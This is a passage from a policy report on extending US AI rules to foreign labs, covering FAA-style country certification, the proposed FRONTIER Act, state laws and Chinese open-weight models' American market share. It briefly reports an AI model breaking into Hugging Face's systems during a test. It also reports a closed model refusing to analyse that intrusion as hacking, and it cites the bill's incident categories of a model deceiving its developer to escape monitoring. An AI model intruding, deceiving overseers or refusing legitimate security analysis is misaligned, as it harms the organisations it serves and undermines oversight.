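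Airlines from a Category 2 country may keep their existing flights to the United States but can't add any. American airlines may not sell seats on those airlines' flights under their own codes. If a country has no flights to the United States when it fails, its airlines can't start any, although the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions* lets them hire aircraft and crews from a properly supervised airline elsewhere. Since September 2022 the freeze has begun earlier, when the FAA tells a regulator that it has safety concerns and plans a reassessment, so the regulator gains nothing for its airlines by delaying the inspection.

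The FAA's main evidence that the programme works comes from its policy statement in the Federal Register (2022). In the early assessments, two-thirds of foreign authorities had deficiencies, whereas 90% of rated countries had reached Category 1 by 2022. But these figures cover different groups of countries, because the FAA removes a country from the list once its airlines stop serving the United States and contact with its regulator lapses. Some of the improvement may therefore come from countries with weak regulators leaving the list. Following a single country from downgrade to recovery is a better test.

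### Mexico, 2021 to 2023

The FAA reassessed Mexico's aviation authority, AFAC, between October 2020 and February 2021. On 25 May 2021 it announced Mexico's downgrade to Category 2 in *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico’s Safety Assessment* (2021), citing several areas in which Mexico fell short of ICAO's minimum standards. It offered expertise and resources to help fix these shortfalls.

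Mexican airlines lost the right to add American routes, and Delta had to take its code off flights operated by its partner Aeromexico. According to AIN's *FAA Downgrades Mexico’s Safety Rating to Category 2* (2021), Delta's president said the decision was "not about Aeromexico" but about whether the Mexican regulator had the right protocols. Aeromexico was thus penalized for failings it could not correct itself, which gave it a strong reason to press its government. Many smaller charter operators lost access to American destinations altogether, according to NBAA, the trade association for American business aviation. Holmes (2023), in *Mexico’s Airlines Safety Upgrade May Be The Lift Investors Have Been Waiting*, put the industry's losses above $1 billion, but this is at best a rough estimate because it comes from a fund manager's column.

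Mexico took nearly 28 months to regain its Category 1 rating. Mexico News Daily's *Mexico continues to fall short on aviation safety* reported that the FAA had carried out seven reviews since the downgrade and that Mexico had apparently failed the latest. In spring 2023 Mexico's Congress amended the civil aviation law, partly to regain the rating. American experts visited repeatedly under technical assistance agreements, and the FAA restored Category 1 on 14 September 2023. Its announcement, *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023), credited this work but did not list the individual reforms.

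The rating covers only flights to the United States and codeshares with American airlines. But the same Mexican authority also supervises domestic flights, so better laws and better-trained inspectors presumably improved that supervision too. By setting a condition on access to its routes, the United States changed how Mexico regulated its own aviation industry.

### Whether the same conditions hold for AI

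Both rules threatened foreigners with losses they could not make up elsewhere. Banks could not easily replace American securities, and Mexican airlines could not replace routes to their largest neighbour. Most Chinese AI labs depend much less on American customers, but FATCA also reached banks without American clients because they held American investments. The AI equivalent would be something that a lab needs even if it sells nothing in the United States, most obviously advanced chips. Washington already withholds many of these from China for other reasons, so it can't use the threat of withholding those chips to enforce AI rules, though it could offer to restore supplies in return for compliance.

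Both agencies also have something definite to check. The IRS can compare a bank's report on an American client with that client's own tax return, since FATCA also made Americans declare their foreign assets. FAA inspectors can read laws, training files and inspection records, and they can examine foreign aircraft that land at American airports. An AI lab's training runs are harder to check than its finished models, partly because developers can quickly modify or hide software, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024). An aviation-style assessment would avoid part of this problem by examining the foreign regulator, including its legal powers, technical staff and access to data centres. That would establish whether a government could enforce a rule on its labs, but a government able to do so might still choose not to.

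Foreign governments cooperated because the rules required them to give up little that they wanted to protect. A bank that reported its American clients was not at a disadvantage, because its competitors reported theirs too. Mexico had already promised to meet ICAO's standards and had its own reasons to want safe flights. AI has no equivalent body of agreed standards. According to *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026), the international networks through which countries accept one another's accredited inspectors still need to be extended to AI.

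China cooperated in these two cases more than one might expect. It accepted the bank-reporting law in substance, and the FAA's April 2025 ratings list places it in Category 1. Beijing seems to have accepted American checks when its companies wanted access and the rule did not hold back an industry it considered strategic. Requiring Chinese labs to pause during training would be a much greater demand, especially if Beijing suspected that Washington wanted to protect America's lead. The two cases are therefore much better evidence that foreign governments would accept American rules requiring disclosure, testing or competent supervision than that they would accept rules meant to slow their labs down.

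### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., July 2023) suggested that states might refuse AI imports from countries that an international body had not certified, much as they refuse flights from countries that fail ICAO's standards. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) developed the idea into a full plan for an International AI Organization (IAIO), modelled on ICAO, the International Maritime Organization, and the Financial Action Task Force, which evaluates countries' defences against money laundering.

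The IAIO would set minimum standards and certify jurisdictions, leaving national regulators to deal with companies. To earn a certificate, a country would need suitable laws and a regulator able to enforce them. Trager and colleagues sketched one possible standard, which would require licences for three things:

- **Large models.** A developer would describe the training method, data and hardware to its regulator before building a model above a threshold such as 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The developer or an outside evaluator would assess the dangers, and the regulator would control release.
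- **The companies that train them.** A licence would depend on security and on past compliance.
- **Large data centres.** An operator with more than, say, 1,000 advanced chips would account for every chip it bought, report customers who trained frontier models, and refuse to serve unlicensed developers.

These are mostly process rules, which is why the plan matters for the pace of AI abroad.

Trade restrictions would enforce the certification system. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. For example, an engineering company in an uncertified country that used a local model to design car parts could lose its customers in every participating state. Participating states could also stop exporting chips, models and other AI inputs to uncertified countries.

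Each member would enforce these bans through its own laws, since the IAIO would have no power to punish anyone. As is usual with international agreements, each government would prefer that others take on the burden of punishing an offender. Trager and colleagues therefore suggested requiring a country to adopt the trade bans before it could be certified. Enforcement would then happen by default, and a government that wanted to spare an offender would have to make the political effort to change the rules. They accepted that this stricter version would be harder to launch and might collapse if a few important markets left.

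The plan could start without a worldwide treaty. Trager, Kreps and Harack wrote in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major players could set the first standards and draw in others through trade. Small countries could ask the IAIO to monitor their companies instead of paying to build their own agency.

To show that such systems work, Trager and colleagues noted that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, the year governments agreed to create ICAO, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. Aircraft also improved enormously in that time, so the decline is weak evidence that certification works. Their figures for money laundering are more relevant. The share of countries complying with the Task Force's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, but Trager and colleagues conceded that it is hard to measure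 whether money laundering itself declined.

### Objections to the plan

The most serious difficulty is a rival with a large home market, such as China. Trager and colleagues expected certification to become extremely desirable if most large markets required it. If China stayed out, its labs could still sell at home and in other countries outside the system. Trager and colleagues acknowledged that the great powers have less in common on AI than on atomic power or aviation. They suggested reserving board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. A seat might make membership more attractive to China, but its interests would still differ from those of the United States.

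The ban on goods would put much more pressure on China than a ban on AI services alone, because its manufacturers export far more than its AI labs do. Those manufacturers might push for certification, as Aeromexico had reason to push for a better regulator. But the importing countries would suffer too, so a threat to stop buying Chinese electronics or cars would be hard to believe. Customs officers would also struggle to tell which model had helped design a product. The FAA's penalty was easier to impose because it froze new routes and left existing flights alone, and because nobody can disguise an airline's nationality. A milder AI penalty, such as a freeze on new sales, would be more credible but would give Beijing less reason to comply.

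A country might also join an agreement and then train models secretly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) plans for governments that spend billions of dollars on AI projects and potentially billions more on evading inspection. To counter secret training, Trager and colleagues rely on records of chip purchases and on technical checks that a training run took place on the declared hardware. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes a stricter system in which the hardware reports its computing use directly to an international agency, and members restrict exports of advanced chips to countries outside the agreement. Both approaches depend on controlling the supply of chips, so a government with its own chip factories could build an unregistered data centre.

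Two features that make the plan easier to accept also make it easier to evade. National regulators would inspect their own companies, so foreign inspectors could not take trade secrets, but other countries would then be relying on a Chinese agency to inspect Chinese labs. The plan covers only civilian AI. Trager and colleagues left out military systems because arms control is slow and often fails, and because private companies were doing most of the leading work. A government could therefore evade the rules by moving a training run into a military programme.

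Trade law looks like a smaller obstacle. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules allow restrictions that protect life, health or national security, provided they are not arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. A WTO panel might ask how important the goal is, how much the measure contributes to it, how much it restricts trade, and whether a milder alternative exists. Trager and colleagues thought a well-designed ban would probably pass. They were more cautious about rules on how a product is made, saying only that the exceptions "arguably" cover these as well as rules on the product itself.

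Their legal case relies heavily on international standards, because WTO rules favour technical requirements that follow them. This would be a problem if the United States started alone by rating foreign AI regulators as the FAA rates aviation authorities. The FAA holds other countries to standards they accepted when they joined ICAO. An American AI agency would, for now, have to use American standards, which China could more plausibly call protectionist.

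## The FRONTIER Act and the state laws before it

The most detailed proposal for an American standard on frontier AI is H.R. 9925, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is 74 pages long and neither expressly includes foreign developers, as the EU's AI Act does, nor exempts them. Whether it would bind a lab in Beijing depends on its general definitions and on how American courts read laws that don't mention conduct abroad. Even if it did, the government might have no way to collect a fine.

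### Whom the bill would cover

The bill defines a frontier developer as "an entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. The entity does not have to be American. In American statutes, "foreign commerce" ordinarily means trade between the United States and other countries, so a Chinese lab's sales would count only if the customers were in the United States.

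The bill defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The model must also be available or in use in interstate or foreign commerce. A model kept entirely inside China therefore falls outside this definition, however large it is.

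The bill has two higher tiers based on a developer's total revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months, including those of affiliated companies. A developer must pass both the revenue test and the spending test to enter a tier.

| Tier | Revenue | AI spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
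| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish a safety framework, hire a yearly auditor and register |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also submit to continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

The bill mentions open-weight models only in passing, but its definitions cover them. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Posting weights for download allows all of these. The bill also lists releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification", which requires a new report if the change calls for a fresh assessment of catastrophic risk. It does not exempt free models, whereas the EU exempts most of them from some of its paperwork.

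### What developers would have to do

The lowest tier's main duty resembles a product rule. By the time it releases a new frontier model, a developer must publish the model's intended uses, languages, restrictions and release date, and the results of any risk assessments it made under its safety framework. But only large developers must have such a framework, so a smaller lab could have few assessment results to publish. Many labs already publish similar documents with their models.

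A frontier developer must also report a "critical safety incident" to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. These incidents include theft of the weights, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. If people are in imminent danger, the developer must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

Process rules start with the second tier. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release or use internally, and for protecting its unpublished weights. An outside auditor checks each year whether the developer followed it. Every three months, the developer sends the Commerce Department a summary of the risks from its internal use of models. The developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model unless it has registered, which includes naming its main owners.

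The third tier adds independent verification organisations, which would judge whether the safeguards are good enough. They would need a licence from a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. They could see unredacted records, question staff and examine systems, and would report at least every six months. Their test would be whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable, material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. It sets no fine for failing this test, although the Under Secretary's regulations could require corrective action.

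Most violations carry civil penalties of up to $1 million each, and every day counts as a new violation. A missing registration costs $10,000 a day. The US Attorney General can sue for these penalties or for an injunction, and so can state attorneys general who have signed up to receive the reports.

### Emergency orders

The bill's strongest power would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and requires only a preliminary determination. A final order lasts 90 days and requires a written finding, and each renewal requires a new one. The penalty for breaking an order is up to $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful violator faces up to ten years in prison.

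The clause on third parties is the most useful one against a foreign open-weight model. An order binds the developer, its affiliates, and anyone who knows of the order and "acts in concert or participation" with them. An American cloud company that serves a Chinese model under a contract with its developer would probably have to stop. The wording follows the federal rule on injunctions, which courts do not apply to people who act independently, so a university that had already downloaded the weights could probably keep using them.

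Orders extend to modified versions of a model and to later models trained "in substantial part" on its outputs, which includes distilled models. If the Secretary suspended an American model, the order would also cover a Chinese copy distilled afterwards. But it would bind only the American developer and those working with it, which excludes a company that copies the model without permission. To stop the copy, the Secretary would need a separate order against the Chinese lab, which is possible only if the lab is itself a frontier developer. The Secretary might therefore be unable to stop a copy made with less than 10²⁶ operations.

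The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A Chinese company that met the definition could invoke that protection in an American court. The federal government could still restrict its model on other grounds, such as espionage.

### Applying the bill to a Chinese open-weight lab

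Suppose a lab in Hangzhou posts its weights on an American website and sells a little online access to American customers, but has no office and few assets in the United States. Its paid service puts it in foreign commerce. If it only gave weights away, it would be less clear whether it was in foreign commerce. In *Circuit City v. Adams* (2001), the Supreme Court read "in commerce" more narrowly than "affecting commerce", the phrase Congress uses when it wants the widest reach. The lab could argue that a free download is not trade. The government could answer that the lab uses free downloads to advertise its paid service, as many open-weight developers do.

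The computing threshold is a much bigger obstacle. A standard estimate of the operations used in a model's main training run is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters active for each token (a word or piece of a word) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The active parameters can be a small share of the total, because many recent models use only some of their parts at a time. Developers' published figures give these estimates:

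| Model | Release | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3% |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3% |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | 7% |

The estimates leave out reinforcement learning, which the bill counts, and these labs have since released stronger models. But a successor to GLM-5 that used ten times as much computing power would still fall below the threshold. None of the three models would make its developer a frontier developer, and a lab with only such models would have no obligations under the bill.

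A Chinese company could cross the threshold if it had enough chips. DeepSeek reported that V3's main training run took about 2.7 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. At the same efficiency, 10²⁶ operations would take about 81 million chip-hours, or nearly ten weeks on 50,000 H800s. That is a large cluster for a Chinese lab, but the richest technology companies might be able to assemble one.

The threshold misses many American models too. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10²⁶ operations. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Because the bill's reporting and safety duties apply to frontier models, a company that had trained one very large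 model would not have to report on another model below the threshold, even if that model was more capable.

The Under Secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it, which makes sense if the aim is to spare small companies as computing gets cheaper. The sponsors' announcement, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, includes praise for tying coverage to heavy AI investment so that smaller innovators avoid unnecessary red tape. But the threshold would also exempt an efficient foreign lab, and as training methods improve, models below it will have more dangerous abilities. A threshold based on test results would be harder to administer, but CAISI already runs such tests on Chinese models.

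If the lab does cross 10²⁶, its tier would depend partly on its AI spending, which counts only if the developer paid or incurred it "in interstate or foreign commerce". Nvidia chips bought from the United States would qualify. Salaries in Hangzhou and chips from Huawei arguably would not, since neither involves trade with America. A Chinese lab could therefore spend billions of dollars on AI and remain in the lowest tier, with no safety framework, auditor or inspector. The definition of revenue has no such limit. Congress may not have intended the difference, and a court might interpret it away, but a lab's lawyers would certainly raise it.

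The bill would then require the lab to publish a report with each new model and disclose serious incidents. Neither duty would change how the lab trains its next model or delay the work much. The bill might impose more on Americans who build on the lab's weights. The bill's count of training operations includes both the original training run and later modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". On one reading, an American start-up that fine-tuned a Chinese frontier model would have to include the operations from the original run in its own total, which would make it a frontier developer too.

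Large Chinese groups are a different case. Alibaba has shares listed in New York and runs cloud data centres in the United States. In 2025 it announced plans to invest 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. If one of its models crossed the threshold, ignoring the bill would put the company's American business at risk.

### How far American law reaches

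Under the presumption against extraterritoriality, American courts presume that federal laws apply only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. In *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016), the Supreme Court set out a two-step test. A court first asks whether the statute clearly and affirmatively indicates that it applies abroad. If it does not, the court identifies the conduct the statute focuses on and asks whether that conduct took place in the United States.

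The FRONTIER Act would probably fail the first step. Its only hint that it applies abroad is the phrase "interstate or foreign commerce", and in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010) the Supreme Court held that a general reference to foreign commerce does not overcome the presumption. The securities law in that case defined commerce to include trade with foreign countries, but the Court still refused to apply it to investors who had bought an Australian bank's shares in Australia.

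The second step would favour the government more, at least on the duty to publish a report. The violation is releasing a model without the report, and a lab that offers its model to American customers releases it in the United States. The same reasoning could apply to a requirement to register before release. The lab would have a better case against the rules on safety frameworks, weight security and internal use. If it trains, guards and tests its models in China, the conduct those rules govern happens there. As written, the bill is therefore more likely to apply to a foreign lab's sales than to its development of models.

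Congress has the power to go further. Under the effects doctrine, a country may regulate foreign conduct that has substantial effects within its borders. American courts have applied it in competition law since *United States v. Alcoa* (1945), which concerned a foreign cartel that limited aluminium supplies. In *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), the Supreme Court let American claims proceed against London reinsurers, even though their conduct was lawful in Britain. A model trained abroad that helped someone attack an American power grid would have a substantial effect in the United States.

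But even where the effects doctrine allows Congress to regulate foreign conduct, the presumption against extraterritoriality requires Congress to make clear that it has done so. Within weeks of *Morrison*, Congress passed a provision that let the government bring securities-fraud cases over foreign conduct with foreseeable, substantial effects in the United States. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors could add a similar provision to their bill.

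Even under a clear statute, the government must still find the lab and make it pay. A federal court needs personal jurisdiction, meaning authority over the defendant. Sales to Americans would help establish it, and federal procedure lets courts consider a foreign company's contacts with the country as a whole when no single state's courts could hear the case. An emergency order takes effect only upon "service on the frontier developer", and the bill does not explain how to serve a company that has no American office. For civil lawsuits, China accepts foreign court papers only through its own authorities, which may refuse papers they think infringe its sovereignty or security.

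If the lab ignored the case, the court could enter a default judgment, and the fine could grow by $1 million a day. The government could seize the lab's American bank balances or payments from its American customers. It could not expect a Chinese court to collect the rest, because courts generally do not enforce other countries' penal laws. A lab with little to lose might dismiss the American government as DeepSeek dismissed the Italian privacy regulator in 2025. Criminal charges could make travel risky for executives. In 2018, Canada arrested Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, at America's request. But the FRONTIER Act allows such charges only for defying an emergency order.

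Other laws reach companies with no local presence in two ways. The EU requires foreign providers of the largest models to appoint a representative in the Union, so that officials have someone to contact and hold responsible. The American law on TikTok instead exposed app stores and hosting companies to fines of $5,000 per user, and the app stopped working for American users for several hours as the deadline arrived in January 2025. Neither method collects money as easily as the withholding tax on foreign banks did. The FRONTIER Act does not require companies to appoint a representative, and it reaches American hosts only through emergency orders.

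The laws of the laboratory's own country might also conflict with the FRONTIER Act. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. A very large Chinese developer could violate that ban by opening its records to an American-licensed verifier, which must report to the Commerce Department. Governments solved a similar problem for banks by signing agreements with the United States, but the act does not provide for such agreements on AI.

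### California, New York and Illinois

The bill borrows much of its structure from state law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and defines a frontier developer in nearly the same words. Developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must publish a safety framework. All frontier developers must publish reports on new models and disclose serious incidents, normally within 15 days. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from the larger developers.

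New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar to California's law after amendments. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 also treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. That version would still have excluded most companies making cheap copies abroad, because it covered only developers that had spent over $100 million training frontier models, including distilled ones.

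The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists Illinois's SB 315 and the other two laws as closely related frontier-safety statutes.

Neither California's law nor New York's singles out foreign developers. New York's act covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, so a Chinese lab could come under it by serving customers there. California's revenue test could place a large Chinese group in the upper tier more easily than the federal bill, because the test does not depend on where the company spent its money. Under either law, the 10²⁶ threshold would exclude the three models in the table above.

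States can regulate how outsiders make a product by setting conditions on its sale. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small enclosures, although almost all the pork came from farms in other states. The case is a useful precedent for state rules on how AI is developed, but it does not settle whether states can regulate a Chinese lab this way. Courts examine state laws more strictly when they interfere with foreign trade, and a state would have even more trouble than the federal government collecting a fine from China.

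As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan released revisions that would let more protective state laws survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) described the aim as a federal floor that would override only weaker state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that Trahan had not released the full text by the end of the month. If the revision became law, a state could still set a lower computing threshold or add an explicit clause on foreign developers, as long as courts accepted it as more protective.

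### Other proposals to block a model

In October 2026 Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that the bill would let the government block a model only if it first showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary act first and defend the order afterwards. Requiring a court's approval better protects developers against a mistaken or politically motivated order. But if the model were foreign and open-weight, the wait for approval would give people more time to download the weights, and a court order would be no easier to enforce in China than one from the Secretary.

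The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security. Broadband Breakfast reported that Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Companies would have to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and the department could order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. Defying an emergency order would cost $20 million a day.

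That bill covers a system if the computing for its training would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices and its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Because the bill uses American prices, a foreign lab could not escape it through cheap power or subsidised chips at home. But DeepSeek estimated that the computing for V3 cost only about $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The revenue test would also exclude most developers that give their models away. Even if the bill covered those developers, they could not shut down copies of the weights that people had already downloaded.

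The FRONTIER Act grew out of a June draft that would have given CAISI a permanent basis in law, with a director overseeing evaluations of AI systems in the United States and of competitors' systems, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Such evaluations need no foreign cooperation and can inform customers and officials about a Chinese model, but the model's developer has no duty to fix any problems they find.

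### Prospects in Congress

As of early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed only the bill's introduction and its referral to two House committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package might be ready for a vote in December. Lieu also wants his bill passed before this Congress ends. Any bill that is not law by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

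Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Members of both parties support mandatory safety frameworks for frontier developers. But the law firm Crowell & Moring warned that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

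President Trump prefers voluntary measures. In September he signed an accord on AI regulation with the heads of the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). If Trump vetoed a stricter bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. Even if every member voted and every Democrat was in favour, supporters would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

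## Chinese open-weight models on the American market

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost far less to use than comparable American models. It published the weights on 27 July. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* describes the dispute that the release set off in Washington over whether to restrict Chinese models. If Chinese labs depend on American customers, the government could set conditions for allowing their models into the American market, and the labs would have a reason to meet them. The available accounts suggest that the labs depend very little on American customers so far. American companies use Chinese models heavily but pay the developers little or nothing.

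### Who uses the models

The best-known figures come from OpenRouter, an American service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of competing models. In July 2026, Chinese models handled about 60% of the tokens that American companies used there, according to Bloomberg figures in eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026). The investment site GuruFocus put the share at 63% in the first week of July, up from less than 10% a year earlier. When Kimi K3 came out, the five most used models on the service were already from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

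Other counts are lower. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites August data in which 60% of American tokens went to open-weight models from all countries, most of them Chinese. The analyst Paul Kedrosky put Chinese open models' share of business use on OpenRouter at more than a third, according to *How the US and China Can Step Back* (MacCarthy, 2026).

None of these figures describes the whole American market. OpenRouter's customers can compare prices and switch models easily, which favours cheap models, while many large companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. On the other hand, OpenRouter can't count companies that download weights and run them on their own or rented servers. Alibaba's Qwen models have passed one billion downloads, and about 40% of the new models that developers adapt and share on the website Hugging Face are based on Qwen, according to the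 National Law Review.

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China (2026) published the results of a seven-month investigation into three American companies that use Chinese models. *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026) describes two of them. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that had each cost at least $5,000 to run. The third, Anysphere, built the coding model for its product Cursor on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Airbnb says its AI work still runs overwhelmingly on American models, so even a prominent user of Chinese models may not rely on them for most tasks.

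The companies told the committees that they chose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. Uren notes that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. A company can also retrain an open-weight model on its own data. Open weights also helped Hugging Face when an OpenAI model broke into its systems during a test. According to Just Security, a closed American model refused to analyse the intrusion because the request looked like hacking, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 on its own servers.

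### What American sales are worth to the labs

Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid Chinese developers nothing. They run free weights on American servers, so the money goes to whoever owns the servers. Z.ai, for example, released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use the model commercially without paying.

Low prices also limit the income from paying customers. If every American model cost ten times as much per token as every Chinese one, Chinese models with 60% of the tokens would account for only 13% of the spending.

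The share of a lab's spending that it would have to replace if it lost the American market is

a × r

where a is the American share of its revenue and r is its revenue divided by its total spending. If a is 20% and r is 30%, exclusion removes 6% of the budget. Customers elsewhere and investors pay for the other 94%.

MiniMax, a Shanghai lab, disclosed the figures needed for this calculation when it applied to list its shares in Hong Kong. In the first nine months of 2025, it had revenue of $10.9 million in the United States and $53.4 million worldwide. It spent $283 million, including $180 million on research and development. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) and Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) don't list American revenue separately, so the table assumes that it was still about a fifth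 of MiniMax's total and applies a similar share to Z.ai.

| Lab and period | American share of revenue | Revenue as share of spending | Spending covered by American sales | American gross profit as share of research budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | 20.4% | 18.9% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| MiniMax, January–June 2026 | 20.4% (assumed) | 25.9% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2026 | 20% (assumed) | 30.6% | 6.1% | 2.4% |

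The last column gives a better estimate of lost research, because a lab that loses customers also stops paying to serve them. Its figures are based on the assumption that American customers are as profitable as others. In 2025 MiniMax had a gross margin of 69% on its business customers, much higher than on its consumers. If all its American revenue had come from businesses, losing it would have cost MiniMax the equivalent of 4.2% of its research budget.

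The assumed share of one fifth may be wrong for Z.ai. CGTN (2026) reported that 11.6% of Z.ai's revenue came from abroad in the first half of 2025, nearly all from Southeast Asia, but the figure seems to cover only models that Z.ai installed on customers' own systems. Since then, its online services have grown from 15% of revenue to 87%, and Z.ai does not report which countries those customers are in. A harsher assumption for MiniMax would be the loss of every customer outside mainland China in the first half of 2026. At its average margin, that would have cut gross profit by about $13 million, equal to 4% of its research spending.

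Investors pay for most of the research. MiniMax had $1.3 billion in cash and similar assets at the end of June, enough to cover more than two years of losses at the rate of the previous six months. In July Z.ai sold new shares for HK$31.4 billion (about 27 billion yuan), nearly 13 times what it had spent on research in the first half of the year. It also planned to raise 15 billion yuan in Shanghai, according to Caixin Global (2026).

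However, the labs may come to depend more on sales. Z.ai's revenue covered 9% of its spending in the first half of 2025 and 31% a year later. If revenue eventually covers all spending, a ban would take away a fifth of the funding of a lab that makes a fifth of its sales in America. Investors also base their investments on expected sales, so a ban could make it harder for a lab to raise money even before the lab lost much revenue. A lab with fewer American customers would also learn less from how they use its models, though it learns little from those who run its weights on their own servers.

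However, Caixin Global reported that both labs raised their prices in 2026 because demand exceeded their computing capacity. If they lost American customers, they could sell some of the freed capacity to others or use it for research.

The same calculation isn't possible for Moonshot or DeepSeek, which are private and don't publish revenue by country. Moonshot might well depend more on American customers than MiniMax does, given the demand for Kimi. DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund that paid for its early work. Alibaba has a huge retail and cloud business, so American income from Qwen is unlikely to affect its research budget much.

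### Ways to shut the models out

By November 2026, American officials had not restricted Chinese AI companies' models across the market or punished the companies, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report in Hindustan Times. They had considered several ways to do so, partly in response to accusations of distillation.

#### A general ban

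The government could try to ban Chinese open-weight models under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the President block foreign transactions after declaring a national emergency. But the act exempts "informational materials", and federal courts relied on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked President Trump's orders against TikTok. The government would have to argue that model weights are not informational materials.

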